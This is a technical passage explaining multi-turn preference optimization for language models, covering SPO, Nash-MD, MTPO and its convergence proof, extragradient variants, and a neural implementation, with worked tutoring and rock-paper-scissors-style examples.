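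The practical version of SPO replaces the exact averages with samples. It keeps a queue of recent trajectories, usually 10 to 100, and rewards each new trajectory with its average result against the queue. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy. The queue works only if every trajectory starts from the same situation. When openings differ, SPO samples at least two conversations from each opening and compares them with one another. For example, if it samples four, a conversation that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 2/3.

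SPO then divides the reward equally among the steps. In a four-turn conversation with a win rate of 0.8, each turn would get 0.2. This doesn't change which policy is best, because the parts add up to the original reward. Swamy and colleagues found that it made learning considerably faster. But an equal division doesn't identify the reply that mattered. Finding that reply still requires averaging over many trajectories in which different replies came before different results.

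### SPO's results in simulated control

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated robots and small choice problems. Their baseline used the same learning algorithm but took its rewards from a Bradley-Terry reward model, which they kept retraining on new comparisons. This baseline is harder to beat than ordinary RLHF, whose reward model stays fixed. In a separate test, freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made the baseline perform worse.

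The earlier finding that SPO reaches the equilibrium under cyclic preferences comes from a small problem with three options and is about SPO's average choices over 50 million steps. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot lost to any opponent that finished about 45 degrees ahead of it around a circle. The robot kept moving around the circle during training, at an average distance of 10 units from the center. Like the theorem, both results are about averages over a whole training run, so they do not show that the latest policy would be hard to beat.

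When preferences followed a known reward, SPO learned at least as quickly as the baseline on several tasks. It also used fewer comparisons, about 1 million versus 2.5 million, although neither method had been tuned to reduce that number. When the comparisons contained random errors, SPO performed about as well as the baseline in some environments and noticeably worse in others, probably because the baseline's reward model averages out errors across many comparisons.

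A further task required the robot to earn as much reward as possible while staying below a limit in the last quarter of each trajectory. A policy that stayed below the limit in every quarter could earn at most four times the limit, so a policy had to behave differently early and late to exceed that total. SPO consistently exceeded it, and the baseline often did not. Part of this advantage comes from the baseline's reward model, which scored each step separately and added the scores, so it could not represent a rule that applied only to the last quarter. A reward model that took the whole trajectory as input could have done so.

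None of these tasks involved language. SPO's objective also has no KL penalty.

### A value that depends on two policies

Shani and colleagues add the penalty and define a value for each reply in a conversation. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the expected future payoff of taking an action in a state and then following a certain policy. Their preference-based version is

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi') - \alpha \sum_{h'=h}^{H} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_{h'}] \;\Big|\; x_h, y_h\Big].$$

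The vertical bar fixes the starting point, where the transcript is $x_h$ and the model has just given reply $y_h$. The user then answers, and $\pi$ generates all the remaining replies. The expectation averages over these later messages from both sides.

The first term, $P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi')$, is the chance that the finished conversation beats one held by the opponent $\pi'$, averaged over the conversations the opponent might have. The value of a reply therefore depends on two policies, because $\pi$ determines how the conversation continues and $\pi'$ determines the conversations it is compared with. Replacing the first term with a learned Bradley-Terry score gives the Q-function for multi-turn RLHF.

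The second term adds up the penalties from the current turn onward. It omits earlier penalties because the current reply cannot change them. The penalty at turn $h$ depends on the policy's whole distribution of replies in that state, so it lowers the value of every candidate reply by the same amount. Later penalties can differ between candidates because different replies lead to different states.

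The value of a state, $V_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h)$, is the average of the Q-function over the replies that $\pi$ might give. Both functions can be calculated backward from the end:

$$V_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_{H+1}) = P(x_{H+1} \succ \pi'),$$

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{h+1}}\big[V_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_{h+1})\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h].$$

At the opening, the value equals the policy's overall win rate minus its total penalty.

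### A two-turn tutoring example

Suppose a student writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and asks what went wrong. The tutor can explain the correct method at once or ask how the student got 2/5. A rater who sees only these two replies prefers the explanation 70% of the time, because it answers the question.

After an explanation, the tutor sets a similar problem. The student understands the mistake 20% of the time and merely copies the method the other 80%. After a question, the student shows their work 80% of the time and gets annoyed and gives up the other 20%. When the student shows their work, the tutor corrects the faulty step 75% of the time, which leads the student to understand the mistake. The other 25% of the time, the tutor writes out the full solution and the student copies it.

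Training has just begun, so $\pi = \mu$ and all penalties are zero. The policy explains half the time and asks half the time. The opponent is the same policy, so 40% of its conversations end with a student who understands, 50% with one who copies, and 10% with one who gives up. Raters prefer understanding to copying 90% of the time and to giving up every time, and they prefer copying to giving up 80% of the time. When two conversations end the same way, raters prefer each one half the time.

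| Ending | Share of opponent's conversations | Chance of beating the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Student understands | 40% | 0.75 |
| Student copies the method | 50% | 0.37 |
| Student gives up | 10% | 0.15 |

The first win rate, for example, is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.75$. When a student shows their work, correcting the step has a Q-value of 0.75 and writing out the solution has a Q-value of 0.37. The policy chooses these with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the value of that state is $0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.37 = 0.655$.

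The first-turn values follow from these:

$$Q(\text{ask}) = 0.8 \times 0.655 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.554,$$

$$Q(\text{explain}) = 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.37 = 0.446.$$

The question has the higher value even though most raters would prefer the explanation after one turn. That ranking depends on what the tutor does next. If the tutor always wrote out the solution after seeing the student's work, and the opponent stayed the same, the question's value would fall to $0.8 \times 0.37 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.326$, which is lower than the explanation's.

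In training, the algorithm receives a win or loss from each comparison rather than these averages. It uses that result as a noisy estimate of the value of every reply in the conversation. With such results, the difference of 0.108 would reach twice its standard error after about 170 conversations with each first reply. A preference model that returns a probability instead of a single choice reduces the noise.

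### Why the opponent starts from the beginning

In the Q-function, $\pi$ continues from the current state, while $\pi'$ generates a complete conversation from the opening. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem peculiar, but they reason that a good policy must be preferred to every alternative, including policies that would never have reached the current state.

Starting both policies from the current state would make the values useless for judging earlier replies. In self-play the two policies are the same, so each would win half the time from any state. The state in which the annoyed student gives up would have a value of 0.5 instead of 0.15, and the state in which the student shows their work would also have a value of 0.5. Asking and explaining would then both have a value of 0.5, so the first reply would receive no training signal.

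The starting point can also change which reply is best within a state. Suppose a tutor has begun rudely and can either apologize or make a joke. The apology always leads to a conversation of quality 3, while the joke leads to quality 10 in 40% of cases and quality 2 in the rest. If the higher-quality conversation always wins, the apology beats the joke 60% of the time. But against an opponent that avoids the rude opening and always reaches quality 5, the apology never wins and the joke wins 40% of the time, so the preference-based Q-function favors the joke.

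This arrangement also requires less computation, because one complete conversation from the opponent can serve as the comparison for every turn of the first conversation. If the opponent had to start from the current state, the algorithm would need a new continuation and a new comparison at each turn.

### From a global game to one problem per state

A Q-value describes what happens if one reply changes and the policy stays the same afterward. Training changes the policy at many states at once, and changes at early turns affect how often the model reaches later states. The value difference lemma shows how to add up these effects. For a current policy $\pi$, a candidate replacement $\tilde\pi$ and a fixed opponent $\pi'$, it can be written as

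$$P_\alpha(\tilde\pi \succ \pi') - P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \langle \tilde\pi - \pi,\, Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}\rangle[x_h] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h]\Big].$$

The angle brackets stand for a sum over replies, $\sum_y \big(\tilde\pi(y \mid x_h) - \pi(y \mid x_h)\big)\,Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x_h,y)$. This sum is positive when the candidate moves probability toward replies with higher Q-values. The total improvement is the sum, over the states the candidate visits, of the improvement at each state minus any increase in the penalty there.

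The proof tracks the value that each state in a conversation held by $\tilde\pi$ would have if $\pi$ took over from there. This value changes between turns because $\tilde\pi$ chooses replies differently from $\pi$. When we add up the changes, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value of $\pi$ at the opening and the payoff of $\tilde\pi$ at the end. Their difference, once both policies' penalties are included, is the improvement.

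In the tutoring example, suppose the candidate asks a question 70% of the time instead of 50%, and corrects the faulty step 95% of the time instead of 75%. The first change contributes $0.2 \times (0.554 - 0.446) = 0.0216$. The second improves the value of its state by $0.2 \times (0.75 - 0.37) = 0.076$. The candidate reaches that state in $0.7 \times 0.8 = 56\%$ of conversations, so the second change contributes about 0.0426. The candidate's win rate against the old policy is therefore about 56.4%, and calculating it directly from the candidate's endings gives the same number. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty for these changes is about 0.016, so the net gain is 0.048.

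We can therefore improve the policy one state at a time. At each state $x$, the algorithm looks for reply probabilities that increase

$$\sum_y \tilde\pi(y \mid x)\,Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(x,y) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x].$$

Keeping the old probabilities leaves this quantity unchanged, so the best choice is never worse. If no state becomes worse, every term in the lemma's sum is zero or positive, and the candidate does at least as well as $\pi$ overall. This holds whichever states the new policy visits, so the algorithm doesn't have to predict how changes at early turns will affect the mix of later states.

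However, the lemma applies only when the opponent is fixed. In self-play, the improved policy becomes the next opponent, so successive improvements can cycle. With strategies A, B and C and no penalty, best responses would lead from A to C to B and back to A. MTPO uses the same values but limits how far the policy moves at each step, which lets Shani and colleagues prove that it converges.

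## Multi-turn preference optimization: the mirror descent update and its convergence proof

MTPO controls the size of each policy change with mirror descent, a method that Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin set out in a 1983 book on optimization. Ordinary gradient ascent would add a multiple of each reply's value to its probability, which can push a rare reply below zero. Mirror descent instead looks for the policy with the highest average value after subtracting a divergence from the current policy. If $g(y)$ is the value of reply $y$ and the divergence is KL, one step is

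$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\, g(y) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta g(y)}.$$

This is the problem that DPO starts from, with the current policy $\pi_t$ in place of $\mu$ and $1/\eta$ in place of $\alpha$, so it has the same kind of solution. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the policy moves. If two replies are equally likely and have values of 0.6 and 0.4, a step with $\eta = 1$ changes their probabilities to 55% and 45%, and a step with $\eta = 10$ changes them to 88% and 12%.

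### Why plain self-play goes in circles

In plain self-play without a penalty, the value of a reply is its win rate against the current policy, $g(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$. Small steps are not enough to make this converge. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging over the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ gives an exact formula for the distance to equilibrium after one step:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\,\pi_t) + \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} - \eta\, P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t).$$

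In the game with strategies A, B and C, the equilibrium policy wins half the time against any policy, so the last term is $\eta/2$. The logarithm is at least $\eta$ times the average win rate of $\pi_t$ against itself, which is also $\eta/2$. The distance therefore never shrinks, and it grows whenever the strategies in use have unequal win rates. Starting from equal shares with $\eta = 1$, the distance rises from 0.134 to 0.137 in one step. The policy favors A, then C, then B, which is the same order that best responses follow.

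The average of all these policies does approach the equilibrium. For any fixed opponent $\pi$, each update satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) - \eta\big(P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big) + 2\eta^2.$$

If an opponent keeps beating the current policy, the updates move the policy toward that opponent. This cannot continue indefinitely because the divergence between them cannot fall below zero. Summing the inequality over $T$ rounds shows that no opponent can beat the average policy by more than $\ln 3/(\eta T) + 2\eta$ in this game. With 10,000 rounds and the best choice of $\eta$, an opponent's win rate is at most 53%.

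A guarantee about the average policy is of little use for a language model, because using that policy would require storing all 10,000 models and picking one at random for each conversation. Averaging the models' parameters leaves only one model to store, but it gives a different policy. Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of parameters as a rough substitute in a variant called Nash-EMA. Their main algorithm, Nash-MD, has a guarantee for the latest policy itself, which is called last-iterate convergence.

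### Nash-MD

Nash-MD is the single-turn ancestor of MTPO. It works on the game with a KL penalty, and at each step it mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

$$\pi_t^\alpha(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\, \mu(y)^{\alpha\eta_t}.$$

This is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities. Suppose $\pi_t$ gives two replies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\mu$ gives them 0.5 each. With a weight of one third on $\mu$, the mixture gives them 0.81 and 0.19, whereas averaging the probabilities themselves would give 0.77 and 0.23.

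Nash-MD then takes a mirror descent step that starts from the mixture and also uses it as the opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\alpha(y)\, e^{\eta_t P(y \succ \pi_t^\alpha)}.$$

Munos and colleagues prove that with $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$ the divergence from the penalized equilibrium to the latest policy is at most $8/(\alpha^2(t+1))$. Moving toward $\mu$ before each step stops the circling because it shortens the remaining distance by a fixed proportion. Nothing shortens the distance this way in the game without a penalty.

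Sampling from this mixture is difficult in a neural version because normalizing it requires a sum over all possible replies. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which produces a different distribution. Suppose both models choose the first word, "yes" or "no", with equal probability. After "no", both give the same two continuations equal probability. After "yes", one model gives the two possible continuations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The token-by-token mixture starts with "yes" half the time, but an equal geometric mixture over whole replies does so only 37.5% of the time, because it gives less weight to openings after which the models disagree.

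Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text, with a fixed weight on $\mu$ in the opponent. A weight of 0 is ordinary self-play, and a weight of 1 means training against $\mu$ alone. In comparisons judged by a large language model, policies trained with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 beat the self-play policy 59%, 50% and 54.5% of the time, while the policy trained only against $\mu$ beat it 21% of the time. They present these results as an illustration and didn't tune each method separately. Training against a fixed opponent clearly did worse here, but the benefit of adding a little of $\mu$ to self-play is less certain.

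### The MTPO update

MTPO takes a similar step at every state of a conversation. The value of a reply is now its self-play Q-value, $Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}$, with the current policy in both roles. If we write $Q_t$ for this function, the update at a state $x$ is

$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot \mid x) = \arg\max_\pi \; \eta_t \Big( \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, Q_t(x,y) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x] \Big) - (1-\alpha\eta_t)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)[x].$$

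Shani and colleagues derive the solution

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta_t}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\; \exp\big(\eta_t\, Q_t(x,y)\big).$$

The first factor pulls the policy toward the reference policy. The second keeps it near the current policy, so one round of estimates cannot undo all earlier learning. The exponential makes replies with higher Q-values more likely. The first two factors together are the geometric mixture from Nash-MD, so MTPO and Nash-MD start each step from the same point. They differ in the opponent, which is the mixture in Nash-MD and the current policy in MTPO.

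If an update leaves the policy unchanged, setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the formula gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi}(x,y)/\alpha}.$$

These reply probabilities maximize the average Q-value minus the KL penalty at each state. By the value difference lemma, no other policy scores better against $\pi$, so $\pi$ is the equilibrium.

In the tutoring example, asking how the student got the answer has a Q-value of 0.554, against 0.446 for explaining the method. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and the first step has $\eta = 10$, the update raises the probability of asking from 50% to 75%. Once the student has shown their work, correcting the faulty step has a Q-value of 0.75, against 0.37 for writing out the solution, and the same update raises the probability of correcting the step from 75% to 99%. Both changes use values calculated for the old policy, so the algorithm must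 recalculate the values for the new one. A tutor who nearly always corrects the faulty step makes asking more valuable, but this tutor is also a stronger opponent.

### Two updates by hand

The game with strategies A, B and C has one turn, so the Q-value is the win rate minus a penalty that is the same for all three strategies and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Let $\mu$ play each strategy with probability 1/3, let $\alpha = 0.1$, and start from $\pi_0 = \mu$. The step size in the convergence theorem, $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$, is 10 for the first update and 6.67 for the second.

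Strategies A, B and C win 60%, 50% and 40% of the time against $\mu$. In the first update, $\alpha\eta_0 = 1$, so the exponent on $\pi_0$ is zero and the new weights are proportional to $e^{6}$, $e^{5}$ and $e^{4}$. This gives A a share of 66.5%, B 24.5% and C 9.0%.

Against this new policy, A wins 58.9%, B 27.0% and C 46.9%. The second update raises $\mu$ to the power 2/3 and $\pi_1$ to the power 1/3, then multiplies their product by $e^{6.67 \times 0.589}$ for A and by the corresponding factors for B and C. The resulting weights are in the ratio $1 : 0.085 : 0.230$, so the shares become 76.0%, 6.5% and 17.5%.

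| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0 = \mu$ | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.10 |
| $\pi_1$ | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.21 |
| $\pi_2$ | 76.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 0.14 |
| $\pi_3$ | 59.6% | 5.2% | 35.2% | 0.09 |
| $\pi_5$ | 43.1% | 12.7% | 44.2% | 0.03 |
| $\pi_{10}$ | 49.8% | 20.9% | 29.3% | 0.01 |
| Equilibrium | 51.7% | 16.5% | 31.8% | 0 |

The first update overshoots and leaves the policy farther from the equilibrium than it started. A then becomes so common that C gains share, and the rise of C later causes B to recover. The shares still rotate in the order A, C, B, but each rotation ends closer to the equilibrium.

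### The convergence theorem

Shani and colleagues prove that this happens in every preference game with finitely many states and replies. With the step sizes above, MTPO satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}_p(\pi^*_\alpha\,\|\,\pi_t) \le \frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2\,(t+1)}$$

at every iteration $t$. Here $Q_{\max}$ is a bound on the size of the Q-values. The result covers the latest policy. It applies to conversations with any fixed number of turns and with random users, and it doesn't require preferences to follow a score.

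The proof shows that, apart from a small error, each update reduces the distance from the equilibrium policy to the current policy by a fixed proportion.

**One state.** The MTPO update is an ordinary mirror descent step in which the value of a reply is

$$g_t(x,y) = Q_t(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term lowers the value of replies that the policy already gives more often than $\mu$ does. If $|g_t|$ is never larger than $G$, a general lemma about mirror descent gives

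$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_{t+1})[x] \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_t)[x] + \eta_t \langle \pi_t - \pi^*_\alpha,\, g_t\rangle[x] + 2\eta_t^2 G^2.$$

This is the same kind of inequality as the one for the average policy. The last term accounts for the error from using values calculated at $\pi_t$ after the policy has moved.

The logarithm in $g_t$ is what produces convergence. Its contribution to the middle term can be written with three divergences:

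$$\Big\langle \pi_t - \pi^*_\alpha,\, \log\frac{\pi_t}{\mu}\Big\rangle = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\,\mu) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_t) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\mu).$$

One of them, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_t)$, is the distance being tracked. It enters with the coefficient $-\alpha\eta_t$, so the old distance now counts only $1-\alpha\eta_t$ times:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_{t+1})[x] \le\; & (1-\alpha\eta_t)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_t)[x] + 2\eta_t^2G^2 \\ & + \eta_t\Big(\langle \pi_t-\pi^*_\alpha, Q_t\rangle[x] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\mu)[x] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\|\,\mu)[x]\Big).\end{aligned}$$

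The proof extends the inequality from single states to whole conversations by averaging it over the states that $\pi^*_\alpha$ would reach. It uses these states because the divergence over conversations adds up the divergences at the states that the first policy visits, and the first policy here is $\pi^*_\alpha$. These states stay the same throughout training. If the two policies were in the opposite order, the average would be over the states that $\pi_t$ reaches, which change with every update, so successive distances could not be compared in this way.

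The terms in the large brackets may be positive at some states, meaning that the current policy looks better there than the equilibrium policy does. But by the value difference lemma, their sum over a conversation is exactly

$$P_\alpha(\pi_t \succ \pi_t) - P_\alpha(\pi^*_\alpha \succ \pi_t).$$

The first payoff is 1/2, because the policy is playing itself. The second is at least 1/2, because the equilibrium policy scores at least 1/2 against every opponent. The difference is therefore zero or negative, and dropping it keeps the inequality valid. This is the only step that uses the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

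**The recursion.** Writing $D_t$ for $\mathrm{KL}_p(\pi^*_\alpha\|\,\pi_t)$, what remains is

$$D_{t+1} \le (1-\alpha\eta_t)\,D_t + 2H\eta_t^2G^2.$$

With a constant step size, this inequality would guarantee only that the distance eventually falls to about $2H\eta G^2/\alpha$. The step size therefore has to shrink, but slowly enough that the policy can still travel the remaining distance. With $\eta_t = 2/(\alpha(t+2))$, multiplying both sides by $(t+1)(t+2)$ gives

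$$(t+1)(t+2)\,D_{t+1} \le t(t+1)\,D_t + \frac{8HG^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

Since $t(t+1)D_t$ starts at zero and grows by at most $8HG^2/\alpha^2$ per iteration, it is at most $8tHG^2/\alpha^2$ after $t$ iterations, so $D_t \le 8HG^2/(\alpha^2(t+1))$. The theorem's constant is 32 because $g_t$ contains a logarithm as well as the Q-value, so the theorem allows $G$ to be $2Q_{\max}$, and $8(2Q_{\max})^2 = 32Q_{\max}^2$.

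### What the proof assumes

The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate row for every state, and each iteration updates all the rows. A language model doesn't store such a table because even a short conversation has too many possible states. The same parameters determine its replies in every state, so a change that improves one reply can also alter replies in conversations the model never sampled.

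The Q-values must also be exact, which would require averaging over everything the user and the opponent might do. Random errors are the less serious problem. If the estimates are noisy but correct on average, the noise cancels in expectation from the middle term of the inequality and only increases $G$, so training takes longer but still converges in expectation.

Systematic errors in the Q-values do not average out. If each Q-value can be off by up to $\epsilon$, every iteration can add $2H\epsilon\eta_t$ to the distance, and the recursion guarantees convergence only to within about $2H\epsilon/\alpha$. With $H = 10$ turns, $\alpha = 0.05$ and errors of 0.01, this bound is 4. A second network that estimates values, as in the neural version of MTPO, could easily have errors of 0.01.

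The theorem also takes the preference model and the users' behavior as given. The policy converges to the equilibrium for that preference model, including its mistakes, and for users who respond as they did during training.

### The size of the bound

How fast the bound shrinks depends on $Q_{\max}$. A win rate is at most 1, but the penalties inside the Q-function can be much larger. The penalty at one turn can reach $\alpha \log(1/\mu_{\min})$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any reply in any state. Shani and colleagues use the bound

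$$Q_{\max} \le \max\Big\{4\alpha H\log\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}},\; 1\Big\}.$$

Suppose conversations have ten turns, $\alpha = 0.05$, and $\log(1/\mu_{\min}) = 100$. The last figure is optimistic for a language model, because even a twenty-token reply has a log-probability of about −100 if each token has a probability of about 0.007. Then $Q_{\max}$ can be as large as 200, and the theorem's bound is about 5.1 billion divided by $t+1$. The tighter bound in the paper's appendix is 320 million divided by $t+1$.

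The starting policy already does better than that. Shani and colleagues also show that the equilibrium is never farther than $1/(2\alpha)$ from $\mu$, because moving away from $\mu$ can raise the win rate by at most 0.5, and the penalty for the distance can't exceed that gain. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this limit is 10. The tighter bound takes about 32 million iterations to fall to 10, and the main bound takes about 510 million. In their experiments, they trained for 50,000 steps.

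An operator would also want a divergence much smaller than 10. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies whose divergence is $D$ have win rates within $\sqrt{D/2}$ of each other against any opponent. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 5 percentage points this way requires a $D$ of 0.005 or less, which the tighter bound reaches after 64 billion iterations.

These figures are what the theorem guarantees, and actual convergence can be far faster. In the game with A, B and C, the theorem's formula with $Q_{\max} = 1$ allows a divergence of 291 after ten updates, while the true value is about 0.01. The theorem therefore establishes that the update converges to the target policy instead of cycling around it indefinitely, but it does not give a practical estimate of how long to train. Lowering $\alpha$ weakens the penalty and brings the target closer to the equilibrium of the original game, but it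 can also make the bound larger.

### Playing against the mixture: MTPO-τ

Shani and colleagues also extend Nash-MD directly to several turns. In this variant, MTPO-$\tau$, the mixture $\pi_t^\alpha$ continues the conversation and also serves as the opponent. If $\tilde Q_t$ is the Q-function with the mixture in both roles, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t^\alpha(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\eta_t\, \tilde Q_t(x,y)\big).$$

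The name refers to $\tau$, the weight of the reference policy in the mixture used in the experiments. In the theory, this weight is $\alpha\eta_t$, which shrinks toward zero, so the mixture approaches the current policy and both variants converge to the same equilibrium.

The proof has the same structure, but the constant is smaller because the exponential contains only the Q-value and no logarithm. The mixture's distance from the equilibrium is at most $9HQ_{\max}^2/(\alpha^2(t+1))$, or about 90 million divided by $t+1$ with the numbers above. Nash-MD's bound for single replies would be 3,200 divided by $t+1$ with the same $\alpha$, because it doesn't depend on $\mu_{\min}$. With one turn, the penalty is the same for every reply and cancels. When there are several turns, different replies lead to different later penalties, so these have to stay in the Q-function, which makes the bound depend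 on $\mu_{\min}$.

MTPO-$\tau$ performed somewhat better than MTPO in the experiments described in the next section. Shani and colleagues suggest that the mixture's extra randomness helps. As a policy becomes nearly deterministic, two conversations it generates from the same opening look alike, and comparing them gives little information. However, MTPO-$\tau$ has to run the reference model alongside the current one to generate text, and it inherits the problem of sampling from a geometric mixture.

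### The same update with a fixed reward

The mirror descent step does not require the payoff to come from a game. The multi-turn RLHF algorithm of Shani and colleagues keeps the MTPO update but uses Q-values based on a learned Bradley-Terry score instead of the win rate. Its latest policy converges to the policy with the highest penalized score, at the same rate as in MTPO. The proof replaces the Nash property with the simpler fact that no policy scores higher than the best one. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so the learned scores need rescaling, which changes how much a given $\alpha$ restrains the policy.

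If the reward in the example with A, B and C were fixed at each strategy's win rate against $\mu$, the best penalized policy would play A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. MTPO reaches the same policy after its first update. Training with the fixed reward would stop there, although always playing A would beat that policy 58.9% of the time. MTPO recalculates the win rates against the new policy and moves on to an equilibrium that A beats only 53.4% of the time.

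This also makes multi-turn RLHF a useful baseline. The two methods use the same update and both use feedback on whole conversations, so a difference in their results is easier to attribute to the payoff than a difference from offline DPO, which also uses different data and a different loss. But each method relies on a separately trained preference model, so a difference in results may also arise because one of those models is more accurate.

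### Faster last-iterate methods

Researchers have since looked for algorithms whose latest policy converges faster. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that, among earlier methods, self-play methods such as SPO have convergence guarantees only for the average policy, while Nash-MD and the method in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) have them for the latest policy.

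EGPO builds on the extragradient method, which Galina Korpelevich introduced in 1976. The algorithm takes a trial step, calculates the win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using those win rates. When both steps are mirror descent steps, the method is called mirror prox.

The trial step lets the algorithm respond to the strategy the opponent is moving toward. In the game with A, B and C and no penalty, an ordinary step with $\eta = 1$ from equal shares increased the distance to the equilibrium from 0.134 to 0.137. The trial step leads to shares of 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1%, against which A, B and C win 60.3%, 47.3% and 40.4% of the time. Using these win rates for the real step reduces the distance to 0.130.

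When the policy is a table of reply probabilities, the latest policy in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. If that factor were 0.95, about 270 iterations would make the error a million times smaller. With a bound proportional to $1/t$, making the bound a million times smaller takes a million times as many iterations.

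Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, prove a linear convergence rate for a broader class of games. Their players care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average win rate, so a policy that sometimes loses badly can rank below one with the same average and fewer bad losses. They show that, for a large class of risk measures, the game keeps the symmetry that lets one policy train against itself. When gradients are estimated from samples, the linear rate holds only until the policy is within a certain distance of the equilibrium, which depends on the number of samples.

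These linear rates apply to games in which each player gives a single reply to a prompt. They don't automatically carry over to conversations, where a trial step changes later replies and therefore the Q-values of all earlier ones. A multi-turn version would also have to estimate Q-values for the trial policy, which would normally require generating a second set of conversations in every iteration. For games with comparisons at every turn, a later algorithm, OMPO, obtains a faster rate with a related update.

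## Running the algorithm on a language model: design and results

The exact MTPO update needs the value of every possible reply in every possible conversation. For language models, Shani and colleagues built an approximate version that learns from sampled conversations. It trains the policy network together with a critic network that estimates the value of each state. They tested it on simulated lessons and simulated car sales.

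### One training iteration

Each iteration starts with a batch of openings. From each opening, the current policy holds two conversations with another language model that plays the user. A preference model, which Shani and colleagues train beforehand on stored comparisons, then takes both finished conversations and outputs the probability that the first is better. If this probability is 0.9, the first conversation has a payoff of 0.9 and the second 0.1.

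The algorithm then estimates an advantage for each reply, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. A positive advantage means that the reply did better than the policy's average reply in that state. The estimates come from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a standard method that combines the critic's predictions with the final result. Without discounting, it first calculates how much the estimated value changed at each turn and then adds up the changes, giving less weight to later ones:

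$$\delta_h = V(x_{h+1}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h] - V(x_h), \qquad \hat A_h = \delta_h + \lambda\,\delta_{h+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{h+2} + \dots$$

At the last turn, the preference model's verdict takes the place of $V(x_{h+1})$. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.95 in the experiments.

In the tutoring example, the opening has a value of 0.5, and the state after the student has shown their work has a value of 0.655. Suppose the tutor asks its question, then corrects the faulty step, and the finished conversation gets a verdict of 0.9. The value rises by 0.155 at the first turn and by 0.245 at the second, so the correction has an advantage of 0.245 and the question has an advantage of $0.155 + 0.95 \times 0.245 = 0.388$. With $\lambda = 0$, the question's advantage would be 0.155 and would depend entirely on the critic. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be 0.4, the verdict minus the value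 of the opening, so it would include all the randomness of the later conversation.

The policy then takes a gradient step that lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{policy}} = -\hat A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x].$$

This makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely, while the penalty pulls the policy toward $\mu$. A separate update reduces the squared error of the critic's predictions. The code rescales the advantages within each batch.

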